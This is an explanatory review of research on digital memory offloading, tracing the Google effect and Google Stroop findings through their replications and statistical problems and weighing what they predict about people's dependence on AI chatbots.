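# Digital memory offloading: what its replication record predicts about dependence on AI

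## What is memory offloading, and why is it used to predict the effects of AI?

Memory offloading is storing information outside the head so that a person doesn't have to remember it. The thing that holds the information, called the external store, can be a shopping list, a saved phone number, a photograph of a parking space, or a chat with an AI system that holds last week's decisions. Psychologists treat memory offloading as one kind of cognitive offloading, which *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defined as using "physical action to alter the information processing requirements of a task" and so make it less demanding. Cognitive offloading also includes actions that don't involve memory, such as using a calculator or tilting one's head to read a rotated page.

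Writing down a list of 47 numbers lets people keep information that almost nobody can hold in mind. The worry is about their unaided performance, which is how well they do once the tool is gone. In Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, Risko explained that people who can store something on a computer probably "won't devote cognitive real estate to remembering it", and will do worse when the computer is not there.

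AI dependence is reliance on AI that leaves unaided performance lower than it would have been, or that exceeds what benefits the user. Either can happen without the other. An accountant who can no longer add columns by hand, and never has to, has lost some unaided performance but perhaps nothing else. Someone who asks a chatbot for things she could do faster herself wastes time even if her abilities stay intact.

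Direct evidence on AI's effects is recent. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and nobody has followed its users for decades. Experiments on computers, search engines and cameras began more than ten years earlier, so people use them to predict how AI will affect memory. Some of those experiments replicate, some replicate only under particular conditions, and some have failed to replicate.

### Facts not stored, skills not learned, skills lost

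Remembering takes three steps: encoding (taking information in), storage (retaining it) and retrieval (getting it back out). Offloading can interfere with more than one of them. A person who expects to have a file later may read it less carefully, which weakens encoding. A person who looks a fact up each time never practises retrieving it, and retrieval strengthens memory. This effect of retrieval is central to the case against heavy reliance on AI in *The Memory Paradox* (Oakley, Johnston and colleagues, 2025). The paper also distinguishes knowing that an AI system can explain photosynthesis from knowing how plants turn sunlight into energy.

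Arguments about AI often confuse three outcomes that need different evidence. The simplest is a fact not stored, as when a driver saves a number and never learns it. A memory test in a single session can detect this. The second is a skill not learned, as when a student has AI write every essay and never becomes able to write one. To show this, researchers have to compare learners who had the tool with learners who did not, and test both groups without it. The third is a skill lost, or deskilling, in which someone loses an ability they once had because they stopped using it. Researchers have to measure that ability before and after a long period of tool use, ideally alongside people who kept practising, so an hour-long trivia experiment cannot demonstrate deskilling even if its result replicates well.

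### Transactive memory, and whether a machine can take part

Much of the theory comes from the social psychologist Daniel Wegner, who started by studying couples. He used the term "transactive memory" for the way a group divides up remembering, with each member knowing who knows what. For example, one partner keeps track of birthdays and the other of the car, and each has only a rough idea of what the other knows. In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991) described how partners learn who knows what. They start with stereotypes about age and sex. Then they agree on duties (whoever pays the bills becomes the authority on money), learn each other's strengths, and notice who had access to some piece of news first, longest or most recently.

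Wegner and his co-authors tested the idea on 59 dating couples. Some people stayed with their own partner, while others worked with a stranger from another couple. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences from seven categories, such as food, history and television, expecting to be tested together. The experimenters then tested everyone alone and counted an item if either member of the pair recalled it. Without assigned categories, real couples recalled an average of 31.4 items and strangers 27.6. When the experimenters told each person which categories to remember, strangers recalled 30.1 and real couples only 23.8, apparently because the instructions conflicted with the couples' existing habits of who remembers what. This reversal is a stronger result than the couples' advantage without assigned categories, which was slim and which the researchers described as not particularly robust.

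Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) wrote in *Google effects on memory* that the internet had already become a partner of this kind, "a primary form of external or transactive memory". Two years later, Wegner and the psychologist Adrian Ward made the case to general readers in Scientific American. In *The Internet Has Become the External Hard Drive for Our Memories*, they wrote that people hand memories to the cloud as readily as to a friend or a lover.

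In *Cognition and the Web*, the philosophers Heersmink and Sutton disagreed that the Web is a partner in transactive memory. They pointed out that, on Wegner's own account, members of a transactive memory system must learn what the others know, send new information to the right member, and coordinate its retrieval. People do learn what is likely to be online, but apart from using tools like online calendars, they rarely send information there because most of it is there already. The dependence is also one-way. Heersmink and Sutton contrast this with a long-married couple trying to recall a show from their honeymoon: the wife remembers an actor, which prompts the husband to recall the title she couldn't. A search engine's suggested queries are a weak version of this exchange. Heersmink and Sutton prefer to call the Web a scaffold for memory. They also note a problem for the opposing view,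 which is that the 2011 experiments stored the trivia in folders on a laboratory computer and did not use the Web.

A chatbot looks like a better candidate, since it takes in what the user types and responds to it. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 knowledge workers who regularly used such systems. The workers developed a sense of what the AI was good at, but the AI kept information about them only until the conversation ended. "So it's always like a restart," one said. The impressions of 14 people are weak evidence, and several chat products now carry information from one conversation to the next, which weakens this objection. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) takes the opposite view, treating AI as a transactive partner, and describes a questionnaire by Akgun and Toker for measuring the partnership. A questionnaire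 can show whether users feel that they have a partner, but not whether the AI system depends on them for anything, and on that question Heersmink and Sutton's point still holds.

The distinction affects what the theory predicts. In a human group, a person who leaves one subject to others takes responsibility for another, and Wegner and Ward see the resulting depth of knowledge as the benefit. A person who relies on a chatbot does not have to take on another subject in return. People may well use the freed effort for something worthwhile, but the theory does not imply that they will. The more pessimistic predictions require only a store of information that people trust, not a partner.

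### How to read a replication

An experiment might find that people remember more trivia if they believe a computer will erase it than if they believe the computer will save it. A direct replication repeats the original method as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same claim by a different method, perhaps with phones and shopping lists. If a direct replication fails, that counts against the original result. A failed conceptual replication is easier to dismiss, since the new method may have been a bad test, but a successful one gives the claim stronger support than a successful direct replication would, because it shows that the claim holds beyond one set of materials. An AI study that finds the same pattern as an old computer study is in effect a conceptual replication.

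The size of an effect matters as much as whether it exists. The usual measure of size, *d*, is the difference between two conditions' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If one group recalls 12 statements on average, the other recalls 10, and the standard deviation is 4, then *d* = (12 − 10) / 4 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the better group would score above the other group's average. By a rough convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

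Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. At the usual 5% significance level, a study with two groups of 20 has about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.5. With two groups of 64, the chance is 80%. Detecting an effect half that size with the same power takes roughly four times as many people, about 250 per group. This matters because published effects tend to shrink when studies are repeated. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* describes a 2018 project in which an international team repeated 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. The team got a similar result for 62% of them, with effects on average half the original size. A replication that uses the original's sample size can therefore miss a real effect. Small original studies can also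 exaggerate an effect, because with few participants only an overestimate is likely to reach significance.

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. Without preregistration, they can try several outcomes, drop inconvenient participants for plausible reasons, and report whichever analysis supported their hypothesis, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. A preregistered study can still be poor, but readers can check what the researchers planned.

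The last tool is the Bayes factor, which helps with null results. An ordinary significance test cannot tell "there is no effect" from "there were too few people to see one". The Bayes factor compares two hypotheses directly:

BF = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none

A value of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if the effect exists than if it doesn't, and 1/10 means the reverse. When the value is near 1, the data barely favor either hypothesis. The value depends on how large an effect the first hypothesis predicts. The odds that this hypothesis is true depend on both the value and how plausible the hypothesis was before the data were collected.

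### From a paper in *Science* to a forecast about AI

Betsy Sparrow was a graduate student at Harvard when she watched the film *Gaslight*, could not place the actress playing the maid, and looked her up on her phone. Science (2011) reported this in its news pages when it published the resulting paper. Sparrow and her co-authors found that hard questions made people think of computers, and that people remembered less of what they expected a computer to store. The second finding is the Google effect in its narrow, testable sense, although journalists have used the phrase for almost any reliance on search engines. The memory researcher Roddy Roediger called the study convincing and remarked that students had relied on encyclopedias long before search engines.

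Much of the coverage was less measured. Jarrett (2011) put the matter as a question in *Has the Internet become an external hard drive for the brain?*, and The Week asked a more loaded one in *Has Google made us lose our minds?* Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function* (2011) went further and said the research "proves" the internet is changing how memory functions. The experiments could not prove this, because they tested 168 students at Harvard and Columbia in short laboratory tasks and did not follow anyone over time. By 2013 Wegner and Ward themselves were writing of a generation that feels it knows more than ever while it "may know ever less about the world", though they also hoped that people freed from remembering facts would turn to more ambitious work.

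Kaspersky Lab, which sells antivirus software, then took up the idea. Its report *The Rise and Impact of Digital Amnesia* started from the *Science* paper and used an online survey of 6,000 Europeans that the company commissioned in early 2015. Among parents aged 35 and over, 53% could not phone their children without looking up the number, while 56% of respondents could still recall their home number from age ten. Kaspersky Lab coined the term "digital amnesia" for forgetting what one trusts a device to keep, and wrote that the results suggested "a direct link" between having data readily available and failing to memorise it.

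The survey could not show such a link because it relied on self-reports, with no memory test or comparison group. Children of an earlier era practised their home number by dialling it by hand for years, but a parent who saves a child's number on the day she gets it may never have learned it, in which case she has not forgotten it. The report then noted that only 34.5% of respondents had installed extra security on their smartphones.

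Kaspersky Lab followed with an American version that summer. *Americans face Digital Amnesia* (2015) reported that 91% of consumers said they used the internet and their devices as an extension of their brain. Within weeks, Fortune based *Is your smartphone wrecking your memory?* (2015) on the survey. The McGill critique calls the whole thing "bad PR", which seems fair.

Writers on AI now cite the same research. In *Doom Researching*, Adhikari (2026) draws on the 2011 paper and later work on search engines to propose that generative AI may intensify the effect because its fluent text resembles the user's own reasoning. Adhikari acknowledges that the accompanying equations have no estimated values. Oakley and colleagues describe offloading as a self-reinforcing cycle and connect it to falling IQ scores in rich countries, though they concede that correlation is not causation. For the Google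 effect, they rely only on the 2011 paper. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites offloading research and a study of satellite navigation to introduce an experiment on programmers. In the South China Morning Post, *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026) lists memory first among the abilities at risk.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, are more careful, citing the 2011 paper "as lineage rather than evidence" because parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate. They also give the best reason to doubt that the old record applies to AI at all. Earlier tools stored information and did calculations but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI can do the composing too. Margondai and colleagues call this a hypothesis with limited early support. If it is right,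 AI could damage learning even if the Google effect isn't real, and confirming the Google effect could reveal very little about a student who never writes her own essays.

### Eight predictions

Each of the following carries a claim about older tools, or about offloading in general, over to AI.

1. AI comes to mind first when people do not know something, and each use makes the next likelier. The first half descends from the Google Stroop effect, the claimed slowing of colour naming for internet-related words after hard questions.

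2. People remember less of what they expect AI to keep. This is the Google effect with a chatbot in place of a hard drive.

3. Handing material over to AI frees capacity for other material. The older finding is saving-enhanced memory: people remember new material better after saving what came before. It is the one cheerful item on the list.

4. The act of capturing something or handing it over lowers attention, even when the person gains nothing by it. The model here is the photo-taking impairment, poorer memory for things that people photograph or screenshot than for things they only view. If it carries over, pasting a report into an AI tool would weaken memory of the report even if the tool returned nothing useful.

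5. Users overrate their own knowledge, because they mistake what the AI supplied for what they know themselves. This would be a failure of metacognition, people's judgement of their own memory, knowledge and performance.

6. Users rely on AI more than pays. Risko and Gilbert argued that people offload when they believe the tool will beat their own ability, and that such beliefs can be wrong. An error could in principle run either way, so the prediction needs evidence of a lean towards too much.

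7. People learn less from tasks that AI does for them. The comparison is with people who did the work themselves, and the test has to take place without the AI.

8. Long use erodes abilities that people already had. This is deskilling proper. It is the most alarming of the eight and the hardest to test, since it takes years of use and a record of what people could do before they started.

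## Do people think of the internet first when they do not know something?

The prediction that people will think of AI first, and that each use makes the next more likely, combines two claims with separate research histories. The claim about thought is that a question people can't answer makes them think of computers automatically, before they decide to look anything up. The claim about behaviour is that people who have just searched for one answer search more readily for the next. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner tested only the claim about thought, in the first of their four experiments.

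### Naming colours after a quiz

In the classic Stroop task, people see a colour word in mismatched ink, such as "red" in blue letters, and name the ink's colour. They can't help reading the word, which slows them down. The modified version uses words that don't name colours. Researchers assume that a word connected with something already on a person's mind will catch their attention and delay the answer by a fraction of a second. If so, a hungry person should be slow to name the colour of the word "bread".

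Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, pieced together the procedure from the 2011 paper and from Sparrow's later account of it:

1. The participant answers 16 trivia questions, either all easy or all hard. One of the hard ones was "Did Benjamin Franklin give piano lessons?"
2. A six-digit number appears, and the participant memorises it.
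3. A word appears in blue or red, and the participant presses the key for that colour. Of 24 words, eight have to do with computers (Google, browser, modem) and 16 do not (piano, hammer, Coca Cola).
4. The participant types the number back in. A new number and a new word follow.
5. After the last word, the participant starts again with the other kind of question.

The number is meant to occupy working memory, the small amount of information people can keep active at once. With less capacity to spare, people may find it harder to ignore a word's meaning.

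After hard questions, participants took an average of 712 milliseconds to name the colour of computer words and 591 milliseconds for general words. That 121-millisecond gap doesn't by itself show that not knowing an answer made them think of the internet, because they were also significantly slower on computer words after easy questions. People read rare words more slowly than common ones, which could explain both gaps. Sparrow and colleagues wrote that they had matched the two sets of words for frequency, but Hesselmann looked up "Google" and "Altavista" in the word list they cited and found neither.

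If hard questions really make people think of computers, the gap should be wider after hard questions than after easy ones:

priming effect = (computer − general, after hard questions) − (computer − general, after easy questions)

Psychologists call it priming when one experience makes a related idea easier to call up. The main text of the 2011 paper reported a significant interaction, or difference between differences (F(1, 66) = 5.02, p < 0.03), but the researchers calculated it on four brand names, comparing Google and Yahoo with Target and Nike.

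### The 2018 replication and Sparrow's reply

This was one of the 21 experiments that Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) repeated in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. They asked the original authors for materials and comments but got no reply (Wegner, the senior author, had died in 2013), so they programmed the task from the published description. They also preregistered the analysis.

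They tested the simpler comparison, whether people are slower to name the colour of computer words than of general words after hard questions. This was a lenient test, because people could have been slower on the computer words just because those words were rarer.

The team planned the study in two stages. They first tested 104 people, which they calculated would give them a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. The difference was in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.26). They then added 130 people, for a total of 234, to detect an effect half the original size. The result was still not significant (p = 0.45).

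A p value and the sample size together give a rough estimate of how big an effect is. For 234 people who each saw both kinds of word, p = 0.45 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.05, meaning that the average slowdown was about 0.05 standard deviations of people's individual slowdowns. The original comparison, from the 2011 paper, works out at about 0.39. The 95% range around the new estimate runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.18, so even its upper end is less than half the original effect.

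After the results came out, Sparrow objected that the replication had shown each word several times, while her participants saw a word only once in a block. She also objected to the memory load, because the new participants held one six-digit number through a whole block of words, while hers had a new number for every word. Her last objection was that the words were out of date. She had run the experiment in 2006, when students knew the names Altavista, Lycos and Netscape, and she said she would now choose words about phones and test them on other people first.

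Camerer and colleagues could test part of this with their data. They reran the analysis on only the first 24 trials, which removed most of the repetition, and again with wrong key presses included, as in the original. Neither change made the effect appear. They thought it implausible that the memory load explained the failure, but conceded they couldn't rule it out.

Sparrow's points about method are reasonable, and a replication team that has to guess at the procedure will get some of it wrong. But her reply also narrows the claim. If the effect appears only when people memorise a new number before every word, it is weaker evidence of what happens when someone can't remember an actor's name. A defender could answer that memorising the numbers makes a real but weak effect detectable. Finding out required an experiment that followed her procedure.

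### Hesselmann's version

Hesselmann ran a replication in Berlin in 2019 as a research project with undergraduates. The students tested 117 people, including their own friends and relatives. Each participant memorised a new number before every word and saw each word only once. Hesselmann replaced the old words with German lists that included WLAN, Spotify and WhatsApp, and had 31 other people rate how strongly they agreed that each word made them think of the internet, from 1 ("strongly agree") to 5 ("strongly disagree"). The computer words averaged 1.06 and the general words 4.94.

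| | Sparrow and colleagues | Camerer and colleagues | Hesselmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of testing | 2006 | 2017 | 2019 |
| Participants | 46 or 69 | 104, then 234 in total | 117 (89 in the main analysis) |
| Six-digit number | New for each word | One per block | New for each word |
| Showings of each word | Once per block | Twice per block | Once in the experiment |
| Computer words | Chosen in 2006 | From the original list | New and pre-tested |
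| Result | Interaction, p < 0.03 | No significant slowing, p = 0.45 | Bayes factor of 5 for no interaction |

After easy questions, the 89 people in the main analysis responded to general words in 830 milliseconds and computer words in 901. After hard questions, they took 825 and 821. The priming effect was therefore (821 − 825) − (901 − 830) = −75 milliseconds, which was opposite to the predicted direction but not significantly different from zero. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect was 5.07, or 16 when the alternative was an effect in the direction Sparrow and her colleagues reported.

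Hesselmann disclosed several departures from his preregistered plan. He set an age limit of 44 only after seeing that the relatives had extended the age range to 73. He kept trials in which people pressed the wrong key, because he learned that the original team had kept them. He also kept unusually slow responses in the main analysis, although he had planned to remove them, and he dropped the exploratory tests. In PeerJ's public *Review History*, one referee asked for results with the older participants included, and the other asked for results from correct responses only. The published article includes both. With all 117 people, the Bayes factor for no effect rises to 9.

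Removing the slow responses, about 7% of trials, makes more difference than Hesselmann suggests. The priming effect goes from −75 to +19 milliseconds, which is in the predicted direction but still not significant (p = 0.19). The estimate is very noisy, since removing so few trials changes its sign. The Bayes factor still favours no effect, by 3.7, but the alternative it tests gives a lot of weight to effects much larger than any in the 2011 paper. The interaction on the four brand names corresponds to a *d* of about 0.27 if 69 people took part. By a rough calculation, the trimmed data fit an effect of that size about as well as they fit no effect.

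The Berlin experiment removes Sparrow's best explanation for the earlier failure but adds little evidence of its own. It had fewer people than the 2018 replication and one response per word, and its hard questions were somewhat easier than the originals (60% correct, against 47%). Hesselmann himself says it doesn't give a definite answer. The earlier study, with 234 people, is stronger evidence.

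A third null result, Shaw (2022), *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty on the 'Google effect'*, was posted on the Open Science Framework, where researchers share data and preregistrations. Its catalogue record gives no sample size, so it deserves little weight compared with the other two.

### Problems in the original numbers

While preparing the replication, Hesselmann noticed that the statistics in the 2011 paper are inconsistent. The supplement gives the sample as 46 undergraduates. The degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of participants, imply 69 for some tests and fit neither number for others. When Camerer's team asked, the original authors first confirmed 46, but after the replication had appeared they said it was 69. The larger number fits the reported results better. Camerer's team had used 46 to calculate how many people they needed, so their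 power in the pooled sample was about 81% instead of the planned 90%.

The choice of brand names is a more serious problem. The paper doesn't explain why the main text tests the interaction on only four of the 24 words (Google, Yahoo, Target and Nike). If the researchers chose them after looking at the data, the p value means little, because with enough possible sets of four words, some will show an interaction by chance. Hesselmann remarks that anyone who picked words this way might also find a "Wikipedia Stroop effect" or a "Firefox Stroop effect" in his own data. A referee had suggested counting how many random sets of four words would give a significant result, which would have been a good way to show the danger, but his article makes only the remark. Each participant's time for each word in a block also came from a single key press, so a sneeze or a moment's hesitation could add more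 to it than the effect under study.

According to the 2011 supplement, however, the interaction was still significant, and stronger, without the four brand names (F = 9.49). If that is correct, the result didn't depend on the choice of words. Hesselmann finds the stronger interaction hard to reconcile with the paper's averages, which seem to show a smaller interaction across all the words than for those four. Only the original data could settle this, and his request for details of the experiment went unanswered.

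Sparrow and her colleagues also didn't say how long the quiz's priming effect should last, so there is no way to tell whether the later words in a block came too late to show it. When one word primes another in a laboratory, the effect usually fades within a second. Here, the quiz would have to keep computers on people's minds through two dozen rounds of memorising a number, pressing a key and typing the number back. Social psychologists have reported primes that last this long, but those findings have a poor replication record.

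### What a failed replication should change

An online atlas of replications run by FORRT, an open-science group, lists one replication of Sparrow and colleagues' paper, with the outcome "failed". In that replication, Camerer's team repeated only the colour-naming experiment. They did not test the Google effect, the claim that people remember less of what they expect a computer to keep, which comes from the paper's other three experiments. A reader of the entry could still easily conclude that the Google effect failed to replicate, and people often describe the result that way.

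Camerer and colleagues chose this experiment because it was the first in the 2011 paper to report a significant effect. They followed this rule, which they call arbitrary, for every paper but one. An earlier large psychology project had chosen the last experiment in each paper. If Camerer and colleagues had done the same, they would have tested one of the memory experiments, and the 2011 paper might have a different reputation today.

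As for the colour-naming result, the project's overall success rate of 62% gives a sensible starting point. The team's own statistical model put the share of true findings slightly higher, at 67%. Suppose, then, that before any replication the Google Stroop effect had a 67% chance of being real, which is odds of 2 to 1. If it is real and half the reported size, a study with 81% power will miss it 19% of the time. If it isn't real, a study with this two-stage design will correctly come up empty about 96% of the time. The odds after the failure are therefore

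2 × (0.19 / 0.96) ≈ 0.4

or a probability of a little under 30%. Taking Hesselmann's Bayes factor of 5 at face value would cut this to about 7%. Given how noisy his data are, the right figure is probably somewhere in between.

That is low, but it isn't zero, and "real" here means at least half as large as first reported. Both studies could have missed a much smaller effect. It would be of little use for predicting anything about AI, though, because the forecast depends on people thinking of the tool strongly enough to influence what they do.

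People may still turn to the internet when they don't know something. At the end of the Berlin experiment, Hesselmann asked participants what they normally do about a hard general knowledge question. Of the 78 who answered, 73% said they look it up online, 18% ask someone, and 9% don't pursue it. He reran the analysis on those who look things up and again found no priming. People can prefer a source, and know that they do, without being slower to name the colour of the word "Google". This suggests that studies of dependence on AI should ask people what they do, or better, watch them do it, rather than measure reaction times.

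### Does one search lead to another?

In a study published in the journal *Memory*, Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2017) gave people a set of difficult trivia questions, such as who was king of England during the American Revolution. They told one group to answer from memory and another to use the internet. They then gave everyone a second, easier set, which included "What is a baby goat called?", and observed whether people chose to search.

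People who had used the internet to answer the hard questions were more likely to use it for the easy ones, and they spent less time trying to remember before they did. According to *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory*, a press release on Cision, 30% of the people who had started with the internet did not try to answer even one of the easy questions from memory. One of those questions was what a baby goat is called, which most of them presumably knew.

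One possible explanation is convenience, since the browser was open and participants' hands were on the keyboard. The researchers tested this by making it less convenient to search. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are...* (2016) describes a version in which participants had to get up from a sofa and use an old, slow iPod Touch. The difference between the groups persisted.

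This experiment is a better basis for a prediction about AI than the colour-naming task, because the researchers measured the behaviour they cared about instead of inferring it from response times. The result still has several possible explanations. Someone who has just looked up a run of hard answers successfully may trust the internet more, trust their memory less, or not have considered whether the new questions are easier. People told to search may also conclude that the study is about searching and keep doing it. Nobody gives that instruction outside the laboratory, so the effect could be weaker there.

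The experiments were also short, following people from one set of questions to the next in a single session. They can't show that a habit builds up over months, as the worry about dependence assumes. Storm went further than this evidence when he said in the press release that "Memory is changing" and that where people once tried to recall something, "now we don't bother". His other summary, that using a source influences the likelihood of using it again, is closer to what the experiments tested.

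Searching again is not necessarily a bad choice either. Storm pointed out that participants were more accurate when they searched than when they didn't, and suggested that reliance might be fine where accuracy matters. Even in these experiments, people often relied on memory when a search would probably have served them better.

There is little independent replication of the finding by Storm and his colleagues. The one attempt that is easy to find is a school science project, Feldman (2017), *How Further Internet Use accelerates Future Internet Use*, which tested high-school students and found no effect. Feldman concluded that "the opposite appeared to be true", but a null result doesn't show that. The project is weak evidence against the finding, which still needs a large, preregistered replication by another laboratory.

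Later writers have sometimes cited the two studies together as if they were equally strong evidence. For example, Giebl (2023) cites both Storm's paper and the 2011 paper in her dissertation, *How to Make the Internet a More Effective Learning Tool*, for the idea that people are prone to google before they try to remember. Storm's experiments support that idea, but the 2011 paper's only evidence for it is the colour-naming task, in which participants had no opportunity to google anything.

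### The same question with a chatbot

Experiments with AI have tested this question only indirectly. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the University of Pennsylvania (Nave also worked on the 2018 replications) gave people reasoning and knowledge questions, with the option of using ChatGPT. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that more than half chose to use it. So people readily consult a chatbot when an experimenter provides one, but this doesn't show whether they would have thought of it unprompted, whether they would have preferred it to a search engine, or whether earlier use made them more likely to consult it.

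In another experiment, people had an AI assistant for about ten minutes before it was taken away. They then skipped problems twice as often as people who had never had it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*. This might reflect the same reluctance to rely on their own minds that Storm's participants showed. But the experiment doesn't test the prediction that people will return to the tool, because the assistant was no longer available.

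Researchers could test directly, and at little expense, whether people form a habit around a particular tool or become more likely to look things up in general. One group would answer hard questions with a chatbot, a second with a search engine and a third from memory, and then everyone would answer easy questions with both tools available. If the chatbot group went back to the chatbot while the search group went back to searching, people would be forming a habit around a particular tool. If both groups looked up more answers than the memory group, but with either tool, then AI would be adding to a tendency that predates chatbots.

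## Do people remember less of what they expect a computer to keep?

After the colour-naming task, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner tested the Google effect itself in three experiments. In each, students typed trivia into a computer, and the researchers then tested what they remembered.

### A computer that saves or erases

In Experiment 2, 60 Harvard students read 40 trivia statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain", and typed each one into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. The researchers also told half of each group to try to remember the statements. None of the students saw the saved text again. Sparrow told Science that she wanted them to "just think that they would".

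Everyone then wrote down as many statements as they could remember. Among students who had not been told to remember the statements, those who expected the computer to erase them recalled 31% (about 12), and those who expected it to save them recalled 22% (about 9). Among students who had been told to remember, the figures were 29% and 19% respectively. Students therefore recalled more when they expected the computer to erase the statements, but oddly, telling them to remember did not help.

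It is hard to say how large the effect was, because the published statistics don't agree with each other. The researchers compared the four groups with an F test:

F = variation between the group averages / variation within the groups

The paper reports F = 2.80, which is just large enough to be significant. But the averages and standard deviations it prints for each group give a different result. With 15 students in each group, the variation is 0.0484 between groups and 0.0049 within them, so F should be about 9.9. Rounding in the printed figures could bring this down to about 7, but not to 2.80. Perhaps the printed deviations are really standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average and are smaller than standard deviations. F would then be about 0.7, and the groups would not differ significantly.

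If the averages and the reported F are both right, individual scores must have had a standard deviation of about 0.13. That is close to the 0.14 in Experiment 4, where students also recalled statements from memory. The most likely explanation may therefore be that the F is correct and the printed deviations are wrong. The difference between saving and erasing would then be about *d* = 0.7. It would be 1.4 with the deviations as printed, and 0.35 if they are standard errors. Only the original data could show which is right. The mismatch makes any precise effect size from this experiment unreliable, but it doesn't show that the effect is false.

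In Experiment 3, 28 students read 30 statements, and after each one the computer displayed a message that the entry had been saved, saved in a named folder, or erased. In a practice round beforehand, the students could open the folders. They later saw all the statements again, half of them with a name or date changed, and judged whether each was exactly what they had read. They were right about 93% of the erased statements, 88% of the saved ones and 85% of those saved in a named folder. With ten statements of each kind, the largest difference averaged less than one statement per student.

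The reported statistics are inconsistent here too. The paper gives F(1, 27) = 4.01 and p < 0.03, but with those degrees of freedom p is about 0.055. Three conditions and 28 people would normally give 2 and 54 degrees of freedom, which would make p about 0.02. The printed degrees of freedom look like a misprint, but they are another reason not to rely much on the 2011 numbers alone.

### Do people remember where, if not what?

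Sparrow and colleagues also concluded that people remember where to find information better than the information itself. Most of the support comes from Experiment 4, in which 32 students typed statements that the computer saved in five folders with generic names like "Facts" and "Items". The students then had ten minutes to write down the statements from memory, after which the researchers asked them questions such as which folder held the statement about the ostrich. Students named the right folder 49% of the time but recalled only 23% of the statements. Science overstated the folder result in its news report when it wrote that students "easily answered correctly".

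This was not a fair comparison. The folder question reminded students of the statement and had only five possible answers, whereas the statement test gave them a blank page. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledged both problems. A student who knew the five names and guessed at random would be right 20% of the time. If students guessed whenever they didn't know, the share of folders they really remembered, *x*, follows from

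x + (1 − x) / 5 = 0.49

which gives about 36%. The reminder could easily account for the rest of the advantage over 23%. And in Experiment 3, where students had to pick the folder from a list that also included "no specific folder" and "erased", they got it right only 23% of the time.

The researchers also argued that students remembered the folder especially when they had forgotten the statement. Students recalled both for 17% of statements, only the statement for 11%, only the folder for 30%, and neither for 38%. On these averages, they were more likely to know where a statement was if they also remembered what it was. They knew the folder for 61% of the statements they recalled (17 / (17 + 11)) and 44% of those they forgot (30 / (30 + 38)). They remembered the folder alone more often than both because they forgot most of the statements, which gave them many more chances to remember a folder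 without its statement.

Guessing could explain why Experiment 3 had seemed to support the same conclusion. When students were asked whether the computer had saved or erased a statement, they were right 61% to 66% of the time for saved statements and 51% of the time for erased ones. But the computer had saved two-thirds of the statements, so students who weren't sure had good reason to answer "saved". That alone would raise the score for saved statements and lower it for erased ones.

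*Internet use, users, and cognition* (Nagam, 2023) made the comparison fairer by giving a reminder for both questions. Twenty-two middle-school pupils read 30 statements, most of them assigned to one of four folders and the rest to none, and then answered questions about ten of them. They got 35.4% of the locations and 30.9% of the statements right, which was not a significant difference. Because they had a one-in-five chance of guessing a location correctly, they may actually have remembered fewer locations than statements.

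Nagam also found that pupils recalled about 45% of statements when they had to give the statement before the folder, but only 16% when they had to give the folder first. Nagam suggests that trying to remember a location interferes with remembering the information. However, the order seems to have been fixed for each statement, so the statements that pupils had to give before the folder may simply have been easier to remember.

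So there is little reason to think that people who forget what a chatbot told them will at least remember which conversation it was in.

### Later tests of the Google effect

According to The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, scholars at the 2018 meeting of the Association for Psychological Science described repeated failures to find that people remember deleted information better than saved information. The article gives no sample sizes or methods for these studies. It also cites the 2018 replication project as evidence against the Google effect, but that project repeated only the colour-naming experiment.

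Several failures would not be surprising even if the effect were real. Suppose its true size is about *d* = 0.36, half of what the reported F in Experiment 2 implies. A study with two groups of 30 would then detect it a little more than a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 120 people in each group. But if the teams that find the effect publish and the others only mention their failures at conferences, the published studies will make it look larger and more dependable than it is.

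That also limits what a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can show. Gong and Yang (2024) combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect. They excluded unpublished findings, so the failures from the conference could not affect the result. They also combined memory tests with brain measurements and questionnaires about confidence in one's own memory, and the individual effects ranged from *d* = −0.85 to 4.38. An average of such different outcomes is little help in judging whether people forget what a computer saves.

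In two experiments published in 2021, Schooler and Storm tested whether the Google effect depends on how reliably the computer saves. In a practice phase before the first experiment's main task, saving worked reliably for some participants and unreliably for others. Those who had reliable practice later remembered deleted statements better than saved ones, but there was no sign of the effect in those who had unreliable practice. The second experiment repeated the reliable condition with trivia on ten topics and found the effect again. Schooler and Storm had also hoped to learn whether familiar topics are less susceptible, but each topic had so few statements that the computer often saved or deleted all of them.

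The McGill Office for Science and Society asks why, if people need a practice run to show the effect, it appeared in the original study, which had none. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Schooler and Storm compared reliable practice with unreliable practice and so found that distrust removes the effect. People who have had no practice could still show it, since most of them presumably expect a computer to save a file when they are told it will. And although the 2011 paper describes no practice round for Experiment 2, Experiment 3 did have one.

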